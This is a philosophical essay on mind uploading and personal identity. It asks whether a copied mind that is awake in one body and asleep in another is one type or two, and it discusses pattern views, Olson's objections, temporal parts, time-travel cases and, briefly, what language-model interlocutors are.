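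The argument is awkward for people who believe that a person goes wherever their memories go, and who might expect to welcome uploading. Locke imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body and bringing the prince's consciousness with it. Goldwater points out that the memories in this case move with the thing that holds them. The same is true of a brain transplant. Neither case shows that a person could move to a new body or machine if only the information in their memories were copied there.

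Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also discusses gradually replacing the parts of a brain. As Goldwater reports the argument, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave seems to survive each operation, and so all hundred. The speed of replacement should make no difference, so Dave should also survive an instant upload. Goldwater objects that gradual replacement isn't uploading at all, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit isn't faxing it, even if it might still be the same sheet.

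This shows that the two processes are different, but it doesn't explain why Dave could survive only one of them. Olson's explanation is that a material thing can change all its matter gradually but not all at once. In any case, gradual replacement leaves one Dave with one brain, who is awake or asleep like anybody else, so it doesn't produce anything like M, with one body awake and another asleep.

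Goldwater assumes that concrete things cannot be in several places at once. Believers in multiple location would disagree, but the argument needs only the weaker conclusion that an uploadable mind is *repeatable*, whether or not it has a location.

### A book or a painting

Suppose a novelist and a painter each want a work to survive. Goldwater thinks any accurate copy of the novel would satisfy the novelist, but no copy of the painting, however good, would satisfy the painter if the original had burned. Google Books can preserve a novel by scanning it, but scanning a painting preserves only an image of it. Goldwater says this is because a novel is abstract and a painting is a concrete particular.

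Walker's reply to the no-branching argument depends on his choice of a play as his example. If he had chosen the *Mona Lisa* and counted tokens, both premises would have been true. Three copies of the *Mona Lisa* are three objects, and the painting survives only if one particular object does. The argument would have shown that the copies do not preserve the painting.

We mostly treat people like paintings, in that we care where they have been. Someone who looked and talked exactly like an old friend would be an impostor if the friend were still at home. The choice in the stroke case seems to favour the comparison with books, but the owner of a badly burnt painting might also prefer a perfect copy without thinking it was the original. Walker tries to exclude this explanation by stipulating that you are choosing selfishly and would rather live with the effects of the stroke than die. Under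 those conditions, choosing the replica makes sense only if you expect to survive as it, but the people who choose it may not all have kept to them.

His theory allows both comparisons. He would be more upset if someone stole the copy of *Hamlet* he had owned since he was an undergraduate than if they stole one he bought yesterday, although the play is the same. Likewise, A and B might each be irreplaceable as tokens and still be tokens of one person.

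Another advantage of books is that we know a copy has to preserve the words but usually not the typeface. With a painting, the slightest difference in a brushstroke might matter. Nobody has found an alphabet for persons that would let us distinguish the differences between two brains that are like a change of words from those that are like a change of typeface.

### How much must a copy preserve?

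In *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, Mandik (2015) compares a person to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. He finds this argument for uploading compelling, but no more so than the case against it. He also imagines two software people who disagree about how exact a backup must be. Jane thinks she will survive only if her backup simulates her brain down to the molecules, while Mary accepts a coarser simulation.

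The estimates Mandik collects leave much room for disagreement, since the largest is more than 10³² times the smallest. One is 10⁴⁵ bits for the information in a human body at the finest level that physics allows. Another is 10¹⁵ bits for the information in a brain at a coarser level. A third is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, on the assumption that a file of someone's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values would be enough. Mandik points out that Mary's backups are smaller than Jane's, so she can store more of them in the same amount of memory, and her opinion therefore has a better chance of lasting, whether or not it is true.

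Goldwater mentions a similar problem about *Moby-Dick* with one comma added or removed, and thinks it is no worse than deciding exactly which atoms belong to a material object. This seems right about the comma, because little depends on it. But for M, the amount of detail we require may determine whether there is one mind or two.

Walker accepts that a thousand replicas would soon differ, for instance because they could not all leave in the same cab. But he argues that this doesn't show they differ at the moment they come into existence. He imagines them all waking at the same instant in separate but identical rooms, where their psychological states would match. In a note, he limits this claim to states "narrowly construed", meaning apart from their surroundings. Two replicas who think "this room is cold" are thinking about different rooms, but the same thing is going on in their heads.

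But if the machine creates A awake and B asleep, they differ from the start, even in the narrow sense.

If a person-type includes every present state, A and B are tokens of different types, and there are two minds. Wiley, an advocate of uploading, defends something close to this in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (2023). He compares a person to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and thinks that uploading someone without destroying the original body initially produces two tokens of one type. Once the tokens differ in any way, which may happen almost immediately, they represent two types.

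This removes the contradiction about M, but if the type includes every present state, a person defined by it cannot survive any change of state. A is awake at noon and asleep at midnight, so A at noon and A at midnight would also belong to different types, and A would not survive falling asleep. Wiley avoids this result by making survival depend on memory. In his view, personal identity runs only backwards, from a later person to an earlier one, so two people can both have been the same person. A and B are then two minds that share one past. This view is consistent, but it no longer treats the continuing person as a type with two tokens.

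Walker needs a looser type, because he says that the traveller whom the newer Teletransporter leaves on Earth is the same type as the traveller of a month earlier. During that month the traveller has fallen asleep about thirty times, learned some things and forgotten others. A type that allows for those changes can surely allow for B sleeping through a morning while A works. M is then one mind, but its type includes neither waking nor sleeping, so we cannot tell whether M is awake from the fact that A and B both belong to it.

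We might instead define the type as a whole life. *Hamlet* does not become another play when the old king falls asleep in the orchard, because the play includes everything that happens in it. But the lives of A and B begin the same way and then differ, so A and B again belong to two types, and the original body must already have belonged to both. David Lewis similarly proposed that two people share a body until they branch, a view that *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* (Walker 2020) rejects.

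In that later work he applies his theory to criminal punishment. The problem already appears in his 2011 paper, where a killer steps into a replicating machine and a replica steps out. A court that identified people by their bodies would have to treat the replica as a newborn. If the killer and the replica are the same type, the court can punish the replica. But if A embezzles money while B is asleep, B should not be guilty of it, even though A and B are the same type. Guilt seems to pass by descent, from the original to both A and B but not from A to B, and sharing a type does not explain this.

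In *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, Nekhaev (2023) instead uses principles from the law of agency, so that a guilty person need not be identical with the one who committed the act. In *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, Mertsalov (2023) argues that the usual psychological account of identity can handle such cases without types.

### A program for waking and sleeping

A person-type could specify how someone would respond to every possible situation, which would make it very detailed without including present states. Schneider's description of the pattern as an algorithm suggests this. Mandik similarly supposes that a person and their upload have the same dispositions at some coarse level, even though only the person has neurons. B would work on the accounts if someone woke him and put him at A's desk, and A would sleep through the morning if he had spent the night as B did.

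A program in this sense is a rule, P, that takes a present state and an input and gives a new state and an output:

P(state, input) = (new state, output)

For instance, P(asleep, alarm clock) might be (awake, groan). Two computers can run the same program while they are in different states, so A and B could both run P although A is awake and B is asleep. This improves on the looser type because it specifies what A and B have in common. But P is a rule about waking and sleeping that applies equally to a body in either state, so we could know all of P without knowing whether M is awake at noon.

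Memories are also a problem. Schneider counts them as part of the pattern. If they are part of P, A and B stop running the same program as soon as A learns something from the accounts, since A can then answer a question that B cannot. If memories belong to the changing state instead, P contains too little to be anyone in particular. Two people who began life with identical brains would still run the same program at fifty, even if they had grown up in different countries.

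A compromise is to combine P with the original's state at the time of copying. Anyone who could develop from that state by following P then counts as M, so A and B both qualify, whatever they do afterward. But starting from the day of the copying is hard to justify. If we started from the original's fifth birthday, M would also include a copy made on that day who had since lived an entirely different life.

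The compromise makes M more like a gamebook than a novel. In a gamebook, the reader chooses what the hero does next and turns to a different page for each choice. Two people reading the same gamebook can reach different pages, with the hero keeping watch on one and sleeping on the other, so whether the hero is asleep depends on whose reading we mean.

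## The objection that a type cannot wake, sleep or think

A gamebook can't fall asleep, even though its hero can. Olson thinks that no pattern that different things can share can fall asleep either, and that this is enough to show that no person is a pattern. He argues this in a few paragraphs of *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* and also discusses the view in his book *What Are We?* (2007).

He accepts that a person is an *instance* of a pattern. But every concrete object is an instance of some pattern, so this doesn't distinguish people from other objects, and it doesn't explain how someone could get into a computer. He rejects the claim that a person literally is the pattern, which he finds in remarks by Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

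### Two Wittgensteins

Olson allows that the pattern view would solve some hard problems. Suppose two societies devoted to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein each have a scan of his brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British society wants to ask about his work but fears that questioning would traumatize him, so it plans to make a mere replica and question that instead. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract foreign visitors. But both would have to do exactly the same thing with their scans. If uploading works, it is hard to see what could make one result Wittgenstein and the other a copy of him.

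The problem disappears if Wittgenstein is a pattern. Both computers then have the pattern, so both contain the Wittgenstein who was born in 1889, and the British have failed to spare him. There is still only one of him, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are copies of one novel, which is how the view deals with branching.

### Seventeen chairs

Olson's main objection is that universals do not change. Suppose someone rearranges the chairs in a room from a square into a circle. The chairs had one pattern and now have another. We might say that the pattern has changed, but no single pattern was square and then became circular.

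A universal can change only in the way that a number can. If a room contains seventeen chairs and someone carries one of them next door, seventeen is no longer the number of chairs in the room. Something that was true of seventeen has stopped being true of it, but nothing has happened to seventeen. Philosophers call this a mere "Cambridge change". The British philosopher Peter Geach coined the term in the 1960s for a definition of change that he associated with Bertrand Russell and other Cambridge philosophers:

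x changes if and only if, for some predicate F, "x is F" is true at one time and false at another.

By this definition, a mother changes when her son grows taller than she is, even if she herself stays the same. Her son's growth is a real, or intrinsic, change because it is a change in what he himself is like.

We can put Olson's argument in three lines:

1. No universal undergoes real change.
2. Every person undergoes real change, for instance by falling asleep.
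3. So no person is a universal.

This argument requires only one body that falls asleep, whereas the puzzle about M, the mind with one body (A) at work in Leeds and another (B) asleep in Lima, required a copying machine. If the argument works, M was not a type even before the copying.

The objection also undermines the rule that one waking token is enough to make M awake. By that rule, M stops being awake when its last waking token falls asleep. But the real change takes place in a body, and M itself changes no more than the number seventeen does when someone removes one of seventeen chairs.

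A defender of the pattern view might say that a person could undergo only Cambridge changes, since we know that something changes when we fall asleep, but not whether that thing is a type or a token. Olson replies that if he knows anything, he knows that he himself really changes, since he is conscious and thinks. He seems right, because otherwise someone could go from agony to comfort without anything having happened to her.

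The premise that universals don't change is also hard to deny, but it matters only if patterns are universals. Olson complains that the word "pattern" is nebulous, and he treats patterns as universals because he can't see what else they might be. Goldwater suggests that a defender of uploading could say that informational objects are their own kind of abstract object. Sets, numbers, propositions and Platonic Forms are all abstract, but they may differ in important ways. So an abstract object might be able to change and still have many copies, and a novel is the obvious candidate.

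### A novel with two versions

Goldwater points out that an author can revise a book itself, not just a copy of it. In the first edition of *Frankenstein*, from 1818, Victor Frankenstein's bride Elizabeth is his cousin. For the 1831 edition, Mary Shelley made her an orphan whom his parents adopt. The text in the old copies stayed the same. If *Frankenstein* is a single novel that used to be one way and is now another, then something with many copies has changed, much as the American flag seems to have gained stars.

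Philosophers of art disagree about whether works can change. Guy Rohrbaugh argued in *Artworks as Historical Individuals* (2003) that works such as novels and photographs can change over time, could have turned out differently and can cease to exist. Because he thought that types can do none of this, he concluded that such works are not types but historical individuals, which exist only as long as something such as a copy or a negative sustains them. By contrast, Julian Dodd, who wrote about *Aida* with Letts, argued in *Works of Music* (2007) that musical works are types, that types are eternal and unchanging, and that composers discover their works. On this view, a composer who revises a sonata has discovered a different sonata that closely resembles the first. If the same is true of novels, the two versions of *Frankenstein* are two unchanging novels rather than one novel that changed.

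Either answer is awkward for someone who thinks persons are types. If Dodd is right, revising a novel does not change a type, and if Rohrbaugh is right, novels change but are not types.

A defender of uploading could give up the word "type" and say that a person is a historical individual with many copies. This would be a real reply to Olson, because a historical individual is not a universal. Being a copy of a person would then depend on history, not just on having the same pattern. If a being exactly like Wittgenstein arose by chance on a distant planet, he would have Wittgenstein's pattern, but he would no more be a copy of Wittgenstein than an accidental string of the right letters would be a copy of *Frankenstein*. Most people who hope for uploading could accept this, since a scan connects the copy to the original.

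Even if novels can change, falling asleep is not much like being revised. Suppose Shelley's manuscript was still the only copy of her novel. When she crossed out a sentence, she changed the novel as well as the manuscript, because she was deciding what later copies should say. If she had spilled ink on the sentence, she would have changed only the manuscript. Falling asleep is closer to the spilled ink in this respect, because it does not settle how later copies of the sleeper ought to be.

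An author can restore an earlier draft by reversing a revision, but waking up does not restore an earlier version of a person.

Other changes in a person may be more like revision. Suppose the company with the copying machine keeps a master file for M and edits it to remove a fear of spiders. Everyone the company later makes from the file will lack the fear, and we might well say that M has changed. It would be odder to say so if A got over the fear in Leeds while B still had it in Lima. The same difficulty can arise for novels, since both versions of *Frankenstein* are still in print. If a reader asks whether Elizabeth is Victor's cousin, we have to ask which edition they mean.

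### Which pattern does the thinking?

Olson also asks which pattern a person is. A's body has many patterns at once, such as the way his arms and legs are arranged at his desk and the way his breakfast is moving through his gut. Only one thinking being is sitting there, so only one of these patterns can be thinking. Olson says he has no idea what could make that pattern think when the others don't.

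The pattern in A's brain may make the difference between being conscious and not being conscious, as the natural answer has it, but that is no reason to believe that the pattern itself thinks. If being conscious consists in having a certain pattern, then whatever has the pattern is conscious, and what has it is A, a human organism. Similarly, if being square consists in having four equal sides and four right angles, then a tabletop can be square, but squareness itself is not square.

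Goldwater replies, as he does about the comma in *Moby-Dick*, that material things raise the same problem. For example, A has a part that consists of everything except his left foot. This part contains a complete working brain, so we can ask why it isn't a second thinker in addition to A. Olson believes people are material things, so he needs an answer to this question too.

This is a fair point about vagueness, but it doesn't answer Olson's doubt that *any* pattern is the sort of thing that thinks. If A is an organism, there may be no precise fact about which atoms belong to him, and a defender of patterns can accept the same vagueness about which details belong to M. But all the candidates for being A's body have active brains, so they are at least the sort of thing that could think, if material things can think at all. Olson's doubt about patterns would remain even if we could say exactly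 which pattern M was.

### Borrowed thoughts

A follower of Descartes believes that he is an immaterial soul, which has no legs. Goldwater assumes that such a person can still truly say "I can run fast", because we can understand this indirectly, as a remark about what his body does. Goldwater suggests that a type could love someone indirectly in the same way, and M might likewise wake, sleep and think through A and B.

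This reply works well for sleep. The Cartesians whom Locke criticised held that the soul never stops thinking. They could say that the body falls asleep and that "I fell asleep" is true of the soul only indirectly, just like "I ran".

For a Cartesian, the soul runs only in the sense that its body runs, but it does its own thinking, and this is his main reason for believing that he is the soul. If M thinks only in the sense that something else thinks, it has no mental life of its own. When A says that he is thinking about the accounts, he seems to be the real thinker, and there is no obvious reason to suppose that his "I" refers to anything else.

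Goldwater's reply requires A to think in a straightforward sense, so that M can think indirectly. But if A thinks, then A is a thinking organism in Leeds, and no organism can travel to a computer as information. Olson points out that the pattern view was meant to avoid this result. It would also be hard for anyone to know which thinker they were. Suppose A hopes to escape death by uploading and thinks, "I will survive." On the pattern view, this may be true if "I" refers to M, but it is false if "I" refers to A, and he cannot tell from the thought which it is. Olson uses a similar point against the idea that a computer could become conscious alongside the person uploaded into it. Each would seem to remember the same human past, and he finds it absurd that neither could tell which one it was.

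M cannot borrow thinking from A if A does not think at all. In the same way, the soul can be said to run only because a body really runs.

There may be a position between these alternatives. When the directors of a company sign a contract on its behalf, the company becomes a party to the contract, but the directors do not. The company has done something that no individual did, though only through the actions of individuals. Similarly, perhaps the activity of A's brain cells counts as M's thinking, even though A himself has no thoughts.

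The company is a better comparison than the running soul because it doesn't require A to do the very thing that M does through him. But a company is a particular thing, with a founding date and debts, and it can really change by going bankrupt. Laws also specify when a director's signature commits the company. A defender of this view of M would have to explain why what happens in A's brain counts as thinking by a type and not by the organism whose brain it is. Aquinas asked the Averroists a similar question in reverse, about how the activity of a separate intellect could be Socrates's own.

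Novels also do things through their copies. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* turned many readers against slavery, though each read only a copy. This is a good answer to the complaint that abstract things can't do anything, at least if we take such remarks literally. But the novel didn't have to change to affect one reader in 1852 and another in 1860, whereas M is supposed to be alert at noon and unconscious at midnight.

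### The program and the run

People who think of a person as a pattern often say that the mind is the software of the brain. Schneider described Kurzweil's pattern as an algorithm, but she does not believe that she is one. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) argues, according to her website, that the mind is not a "program". In her view, a program is abstract, like an equation, and causes nothing, whereas a mind can cause someone to get up and make breakfast.

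At most, then, a mind is something that runs a program. Schneider told Naff in an interview in *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age* that each of us is "a particular instantiation" and not an algorithm. She said that her brain might be running a program, but that this would not make her the program. If someone scanned her brain and she survived, the upload might have her personality for a while, but it would not be her.

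The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects to treating programs as purely abstract, in a passage quoted in Man Without Qualities' *The Mind as Neural Software?* (2010). He says that when an ordinary computer runs a program, the program is also a stable state of one of the computer's physical parts and has a function there. This is a good point about the word "program", which is ambiguous in much the same way as "book", but it gives little help to someone who thinks that M is a program. Piccinini's physical program is one token in one machine, so it can't be in both Leeds and Lima. Because it is a stable state, it also stays much the same whether the machine is busy or idle.

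Suppose a chess program is running on a computer in Leeds while the same program is paused on another computer in Lima. Computer scientists call each run of a program a process. Each process has its own memory and its own state, such as running or waiting, while the instructions are the same in both. "It's running in Leeds and paused in Lima" describes the two processes, and nobody would go on to ask whether the program itself was running or paused. If minds are like processes, as Schneider's view suggests, there are two minds, one awake in Leeds and one asleep in Lima, and neither is awake and asleep at once.

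But a sleeping brain is still active. B's brain regulates his breathing, may be producing a dream, and will wake him if an alarm clock goes off, so in computing terms his program is still running. A paused program is more like a person whose brain has stopped altogether but could start again.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss asks whether a robot called Robby still exists when someone switches him off. One reason to think he does is that we remain persons in deep sleep, when we keep the capacity to think without using it, and Robby seems to keep his capacity too. If he turns himself off and a timer turns him on again a second later, it is hard to believe that he stops existing in between. It also shouldn't matter whether the timer is inside him or is an alarm clock attached to him with rubber bands.

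Other versions of the story suggest the opposite. In one, the off switch pushes out Robby's battery. Someone then prints his memories on paper, erases the electronic record and later types them back in. Pruss thinks Robby clearly does not exist while his memories are only on paper, and he sees no important difference between paper and a disk.

Pauses are a problem for anyone who says that a mind is the actual running of a program. Pruss notes that even in normal use, a computer often keeps a program idle in memory while it does something else, so an electronic mind would keep going out of existence and coming back. A defender could answer that a single run can include pauses, just as a game of chess can continue after an overnight adjournment. But someone could set up an adjourned game on two boards and play it out differently on each. Likewise, if someone restores Robby's data on two computers,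 both runs continue from where he stopped, and the branching problem returns. The two computers might then receive different signals, and Pruss thinks that the program as it runs on one would have no need to fear a pain coming to the other.

Runs can also be hard to count. Pruss imagines ten computers running the same intelligent program with the same input, while an eleventh, unintelligent computer watches them and corrects any that stray from the rest. If none ever strays, there seem to be ten thinkers, one per computer, but we could also describe the whole arrangement as one very reliable machine running one program. If we accept both descriptions, there are eleven thinkers, and Pruss finds it absurd that installing a supervisor that never intervenes created one of them.

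He concludes that computers probably can't be persons, because there must always be an objective answer to how many persons there are and whether a given one still exists. He admits that the same questions arise for human beings if we are made only of molecules, and he thinks only a soul could settle them. Parfit did not think such questions must have answers, so he would see less reason to bring in a soul. Neither view supports the idea that one mind could exist in several machines.

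A similar choice between a type and its runs arises for chatbots. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what people are addressing when they talk to a language model, a program that produces text and may be holding thousands of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that he rejects the model itself as the answer, partly because a model is abstract and does not change during a conversation, a reason close to Olson's objection. People are not addressing a particular piece of hardware either, since a computer in New York may produce one reply and a computer in Texas the next. A better candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real although no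 single machine contains it. But a conversation can also pass from one model to another, so Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread. In the definition quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, this is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because a model carries forward much more information from word to word than the written transcript preserves. On both accounts, two people talking to the same model are talking to two different things, and one can be in the middle of an answer while the other waits.

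Someone could agree that a person is only an instance and still hope that another instance would be just as good. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (Olson 2022) discusses whether uploading might serve our interests even if it could not move us to a computer. In his earlier paper, Olson imagined kidnappers who scan his brain without harming it, create a person in a computer who is psychologically just like him, and let him choose which of the two they will torture. He would much rather they tortured the person in the computer, even if he were completely selfish. He is not very confident about what this shows, but most people would probably make the same choice. Likewise, A might be sorry to hear that B was having a nightmare in Lima, but he would hardly be afraid of it himself.

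## Awake in one place and asleep in another

B's sleep and nightmare both happen in Lima. Perhaps M, the one mind whose tokens are A and B, is awake in Leeds and asleep in Lima, and there is no further question about whether M is awake. Philosophers have developed several versions of this answer, mostly for a puzzle about time rather than place.

### Bent and straight

A person is bent when sitting and straight when standing. The same person can do both within a minute, yet nothing can be both bent and straight. The obvious explanation is that the person is bent at one time and straight at another. The philosopher David Lewis asked how mentioning the times helps, since the bent person and the straight person are the same person.

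*The Problem of Temporary Intrinsics* (2001), a teaching handout, presents the contradiction in five lines. The same lines work for M if we replace the two times with two places:

1. M is awake in Leeds.
2. M is asleep in Lima.
3. So M is awake, by line 1.
4. So M is asleep, by line 2.
5. So M is awake and asleep.

To accept the first two lines and avoid the last, we have to deny that line 3 follows from line 1 and that line 4 follows from line 2. This is harder with places than with times. If your sister is awake in Leeds, she is awake, because "in Leeds" only tells us where she is. But someone who was awake at noon may be asleep by now. Anyone who wants to treat places like times has to explain why "awake in Leeds" doesn't imply "awake" for M when it does for your sister.

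Lewis (2002), in *Tensing the Copula*, mentions the tradition that some saints could be in two places at once. If a saint is wholly in Rome and wholly in Byzantium, and is bent in Rome and straight in Byzantium, the problem is exactly like the problem of change. Lewis adds that philosophers have been much less eager to solve it.

### Four ways to be awake in Leeds

Being awake might be a relation to a place. Leeds is north of London and south of Newcastle, which is no contradiction because the two relations are to different cities. M could similarly stand in the relation *awake-at* to Leeds and *asleep-at* to Lima:

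AwakeAt(M, Leeds) and AsleepAt(M, Lima)

We would have a contradiction only if M were awake-at and asleep-at the same place.

Another possibility is that wakefulness is an ordinary property and the place affects how M has it. Mark Johnston proposed this about time. In his view, the "is" in "she is bent" connects a person, a property and a time. If we use places, M is-in-Leeds awake and is-in-Lima asleep, or, less formally, M is awake in a Leeds sort of way:

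Has(M, wakefulness, Leeds) and Has(M, sleep, Lima)

Lewis preferred to divide the person into parts, with a different part for each moment of the person's life. If someone is bent at one moment and straight at another, one part is bent and a different part is straight. Likewise, if M has one part in Leeds and another in Lima, the first can be awake and the second asleep without any single part being both.

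| Answer | In Leeds | In Lima | What is simply awake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | M is awake-at Leeds | M is asleep-at Lima | Nothing |
| Way of having | M has-in-Leeds wakefulness | M has-in-Lima sleep | Nothing |
| Parts | A part of M is awake | A part of M is asleep | The part in Leeds |

The last column contains Lewis's main objection to the other two answers. He accepted that there are relations such as being bent at a time, but he thought some things must also simply be bent. In *Reply to Lowe* he asks what standing in some relation to straightness has to do with "just plain being straight".

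A defender of Johnston's view might say that having a property is always a relation between a thing and the property, so adding a time or place to that relation is not a problem. Lewis replies with an argument from the British philosopher F. H. Bradley. Suppose A has wakefulness because the relation of having holds between A and wakefulness. Then A also has a second property, that of standing in this relation to wakefulness. The relation of having must hold between A and that property too, and so on without end, so the explanation is never complete. Lewis concludes that plain having is not a relation, and admits that he does not know what more he can say about it.

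Sally Haslanger instead attached the time to the whole statement. Her proposal, adapted to places, would be that in Leeds it is the case that M is awake. Lewis thinks a statement that holds at some times and not others is really a property of times. Applied to places, this would give Leeds the property of being a place where M is awake, and we would still want to know what it is for M to be awake at a place.

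The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fourth answer, which Josh Parsons devised for objects that are spread out in space but have no parts. Such an object could have the single property of being polka-dotted, even though it has no red part and no white part. M might likewise have the single property of being awake in one place and asleep in another. But we can't tell from this property *where* M is awake, because M would also have it if A were asleep in Leeds and B were awake in Lima.

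### Moving B to Leeds

Sider (2004), in *Symposium on Four-Dimensionalism*, defends temporal parts but finds Lewis's objection an inconclusive argument for them. If shape turns out to be a relation to times, perhaps we can accept that.

Wakefulness may be a better candidate for a relation than shape is, because being awake involves responding to one's surroundings, and M responds to a telephone in Leeds but not to one in Lima. But a night porter who is alert only to the front door is still awake, and we wouldn't describe him as asleep relative to the back door.

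Specifying the city also doesn't always remove the contradiction. If B had flown to Leeds and was asleep in the spare room, M would be both awake and asleep in Leeds. We could specify rooms instead, but if A took the accounts to B's bedside, we would have to use the regions that the two bodies fill. When A gets up to make tea, A's region changes but A is the same waking person, so it seems that we were keeping track of the body all along.

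Even regions as small as a body might not be enough to separate the two conditions. Murphy's *Self-visitation and the metaphysics of place, causation, and facts* describes a ghost called Casper who travels back in time and hovers in exactly the same spot as his younger self. The older Casper is white and the younger one is green. Murphy says that mentioning that Casper is green and white at the same place only draws attention to the problem. Similarly, two copies of M might run on the same chips, one awake and one asleep. We could say that M is awake relative to one run and asleep relative to the other. It would be simpler to say that one run is awake and the other is asleep, but then we are no longer describing one thing in two conditions.

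### The traveller and the sleeping child

In *Four-Dimensionalism* (2001), Sider imagines travelling back in time and standing in a room with his ten-year-old self, who is sitting. Sider seems to be both sitting and standing. If the child is asleep instead, Sider is both awake and asleep.

Keller and Nelson (2001), in *Presentists should believe in time-travel*, tell a longer story about a glum fourteen-year-old called Jennifer. In 1985 a strange old woman in a dressing gown appears in her bedroom and persuades her to take up tennis. Jennifer wins Wimbledon in 1999 and retires happily. In 2054, aged eighty-four, she acquires a time machine and visits her fourteen-year-old self. She goes home after an hour. Her clock reads nine, as it did when she left, but her watch reads ten and her cigar is nearly finished.

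For an hour in 1985, Jennifer has white hair in one part of the room and black hair in another. Keller and Nelson explain this by distinguishing external time from personal time, which is the order of events in the traveller's own life. Her conversation with her younger self happens once in external time but twice in her personal time, at fourteen and again at eighty-four. She can therefore have black hair at fourteen and white hair at eighty-four, even though both are in 1985. If the girl had slept through the visit, Jennifer would have been asleep at fourteen and awake at eighty-four. Everyone is asleep at some ages and awake at others, and Jennifer's case differs only in that the two ages fall on the same date.

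Keller and Nelson point out that we could also relativise to place, so that Jennifer has white hair on one side of the room and black hair on the other. They think one of these answers must be available to anyone who believes Jennifer is wholly present on both sides. Otherwise, she can travel only to times at which she does not already exist. A machine meant to send her to 1985 would instead destroy her and produce a new person there who believed she was Jennifer.

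Carroll (2011), in *Self Visitation, Traveler Time, and Compatible Properties*, rejects the answer from personal time because he thinks Sider is both sitting and standing at each of the two personal times. The ten-year-old Sider is sitting, but the man standing over him is also Sider. If Sider is wholly present in both places, it is not clear why he should count as standing only when he is older.

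Carroll's own view is simpler. *Self visitation, traveler time and non-contradiction*, an earlier version of his paper, suggests that sitting and standing do not contradict each other, so we have nothing to relativise. We assume they do because we have never met anyone who was in two places at once. The same might be true of waking and sleeping, in which case we would have to reject the claim that nothing is awake and asleep at once. Murphy agrees that this removes the contradiction but thinks it leaves most of the case undescribed. "He sits and he stands" leaves out the five feet between the sitting and the standing, and "M is awake and asleep" leaves out the ocean between the desk and the bed.

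### Why personal time does not help A and B

Personal time works for Jennifer because her life has a single order. Let x < y mean that x comes before y in someone's own life. For any two different moments in Jennifer's life, either x < y or y < x, even if both fall on the same afternoon in 1985. For M, let c be a moment before the copying, a be A's noon in Leeds, and b be the moment of B's sleep in Lima that is simultaneous with a. Then c < a and c < b, but neither a < b nor b < a. The order branches at the copying, and a and b, the moments we need to separate, are on different branches.

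Using ages instead of an order does not help. If the original was forty when the machine copied her last week, A and B both count as forty today, so M is both awake and asleep at forty.

We could decide that everything in B's life comes after everything in A's, but this would be only a convention. When the elderly Jennifer looks at the sleeping girl, she can think "I slept through this", because she has lived through the girl's night and the seventy years that followed it. But A has not slept through the morning in Lima and never will, and the accounts are not in B's future.

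Sider's own answer to the puzzle is that, on the day of the visit, he is made up of two person-like parts, or stages, one sitting and one standing. Keller and Nelson note that if we grouped together everything in the room that was part of Jennifer, we would get a part of her with two heads and four hands that has a conversation with itself. Anyone who believes in temporal parts therefore has to divide Jennifer by her personal time.

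Markosian (2004), in *Two Arguments from Sider's Four-Dimensionalism*, argues that people who reject temporal parts can say something similar by treating Ted, the traveller in Sider's example, as having two person-like spatial parts during the visit. Sider objects that these parts seem to come into existence when the time machine arrives, so two new people meet and nobody meets his former self. Markosian replies that Ted's *life* is an event, and that events have parts even if people do not have temporal parts. One piece of the life is in the chair and another is beside it, and personal time connects each piece to the rest.

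M's life could have one part in Leeds and another in Lima in this sense, just as a storm can be violent on the coast and mild inland. But "awake" and "asleep" describe people, not their lives, so we still have to decide how many people there are during M's life.

### The same in every place

If M is a universal, it may not need personal time or parts. Philosophers who believe that universals are in the things that have them often accept a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this way: if a thing has a universal and exactly fills a region, the universal exactly fills that region too. If two brown bears were in different valleys, the whole of brownness would then be in both valleys. Likewise, the whole of M would be both where A is and where B is.

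M is like the saint only if it is wholly in both cities. On the rival views of universals, M would be spread between the cities or have no exact location.

*Meeting yourself*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, connects this view to time travel. A person could be in two places at once only if her components could, as universals are supposed to be able to. A person made up entirely of universals could therefore meet herself. But if wakefulness is one of the universals that make up A, B lacks it, so A and B are made up of different universals and are two people. If wakefulness is not one of them, the person is made up of the same universals in Leeds and in Lima, and "awake in Leeds" does not describe any difference in her.

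Lewis knows of no intrinsic property that a universal has at one of its locations and lacks at another. If one brown bear is wet and another is dry, the bears differ, but their brownness is the same. The problem of the saint does not arise for universals, because they do not vary from place to place. If M is a universal, this suggests that A is awake and B is asleep, while M is the same in both cities and is neither awake nor asleep.

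Some defenders of multiple location accept only things of this unvarying sort. Most also accept things that vary, such as time travellers, and then face puzzles about how those things can be parts of something larger. In an example from Nikk Effingham and Jon Robson, a brick travels back to the same moment again and again until there appear to be a hundred bricks, and a bricklayer builds a wall with them. The wall contains only one brick, which conflicts with the plausible principle that anything with a part smaller than itself must have another part separate from the first.

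A common reply is that a thing is part of a whole only relative to a place. The brick *at the bottom left* is part of the wall and does not overlap the brick *at the top right*, although they are the same brick. Similarly, a choir of a hundred tokens of M would have a hundred voices and one mind. But where the brick is part of the wall depends on how it is related to other things, whereas whether M is awake seems to depend on what M itself is like.

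### Two heads and one animal

Plato's sail covered each person with a different part. Anyone who thinks that M has a waking part and a sleeping part can cite some living things that are divided in this way.

*Partial Twinning and the Boundaries of a Person* (Olson, 2023) discusses the American twins Abigail and Brittany Hensel, who have two heads and a single torso. They have two hearts and two stomachs but only one liver. Each brain controls the limbs on its own side, yet the twins have passed a driving test and graduated from university. One can apparently be awake while the other is asleep.

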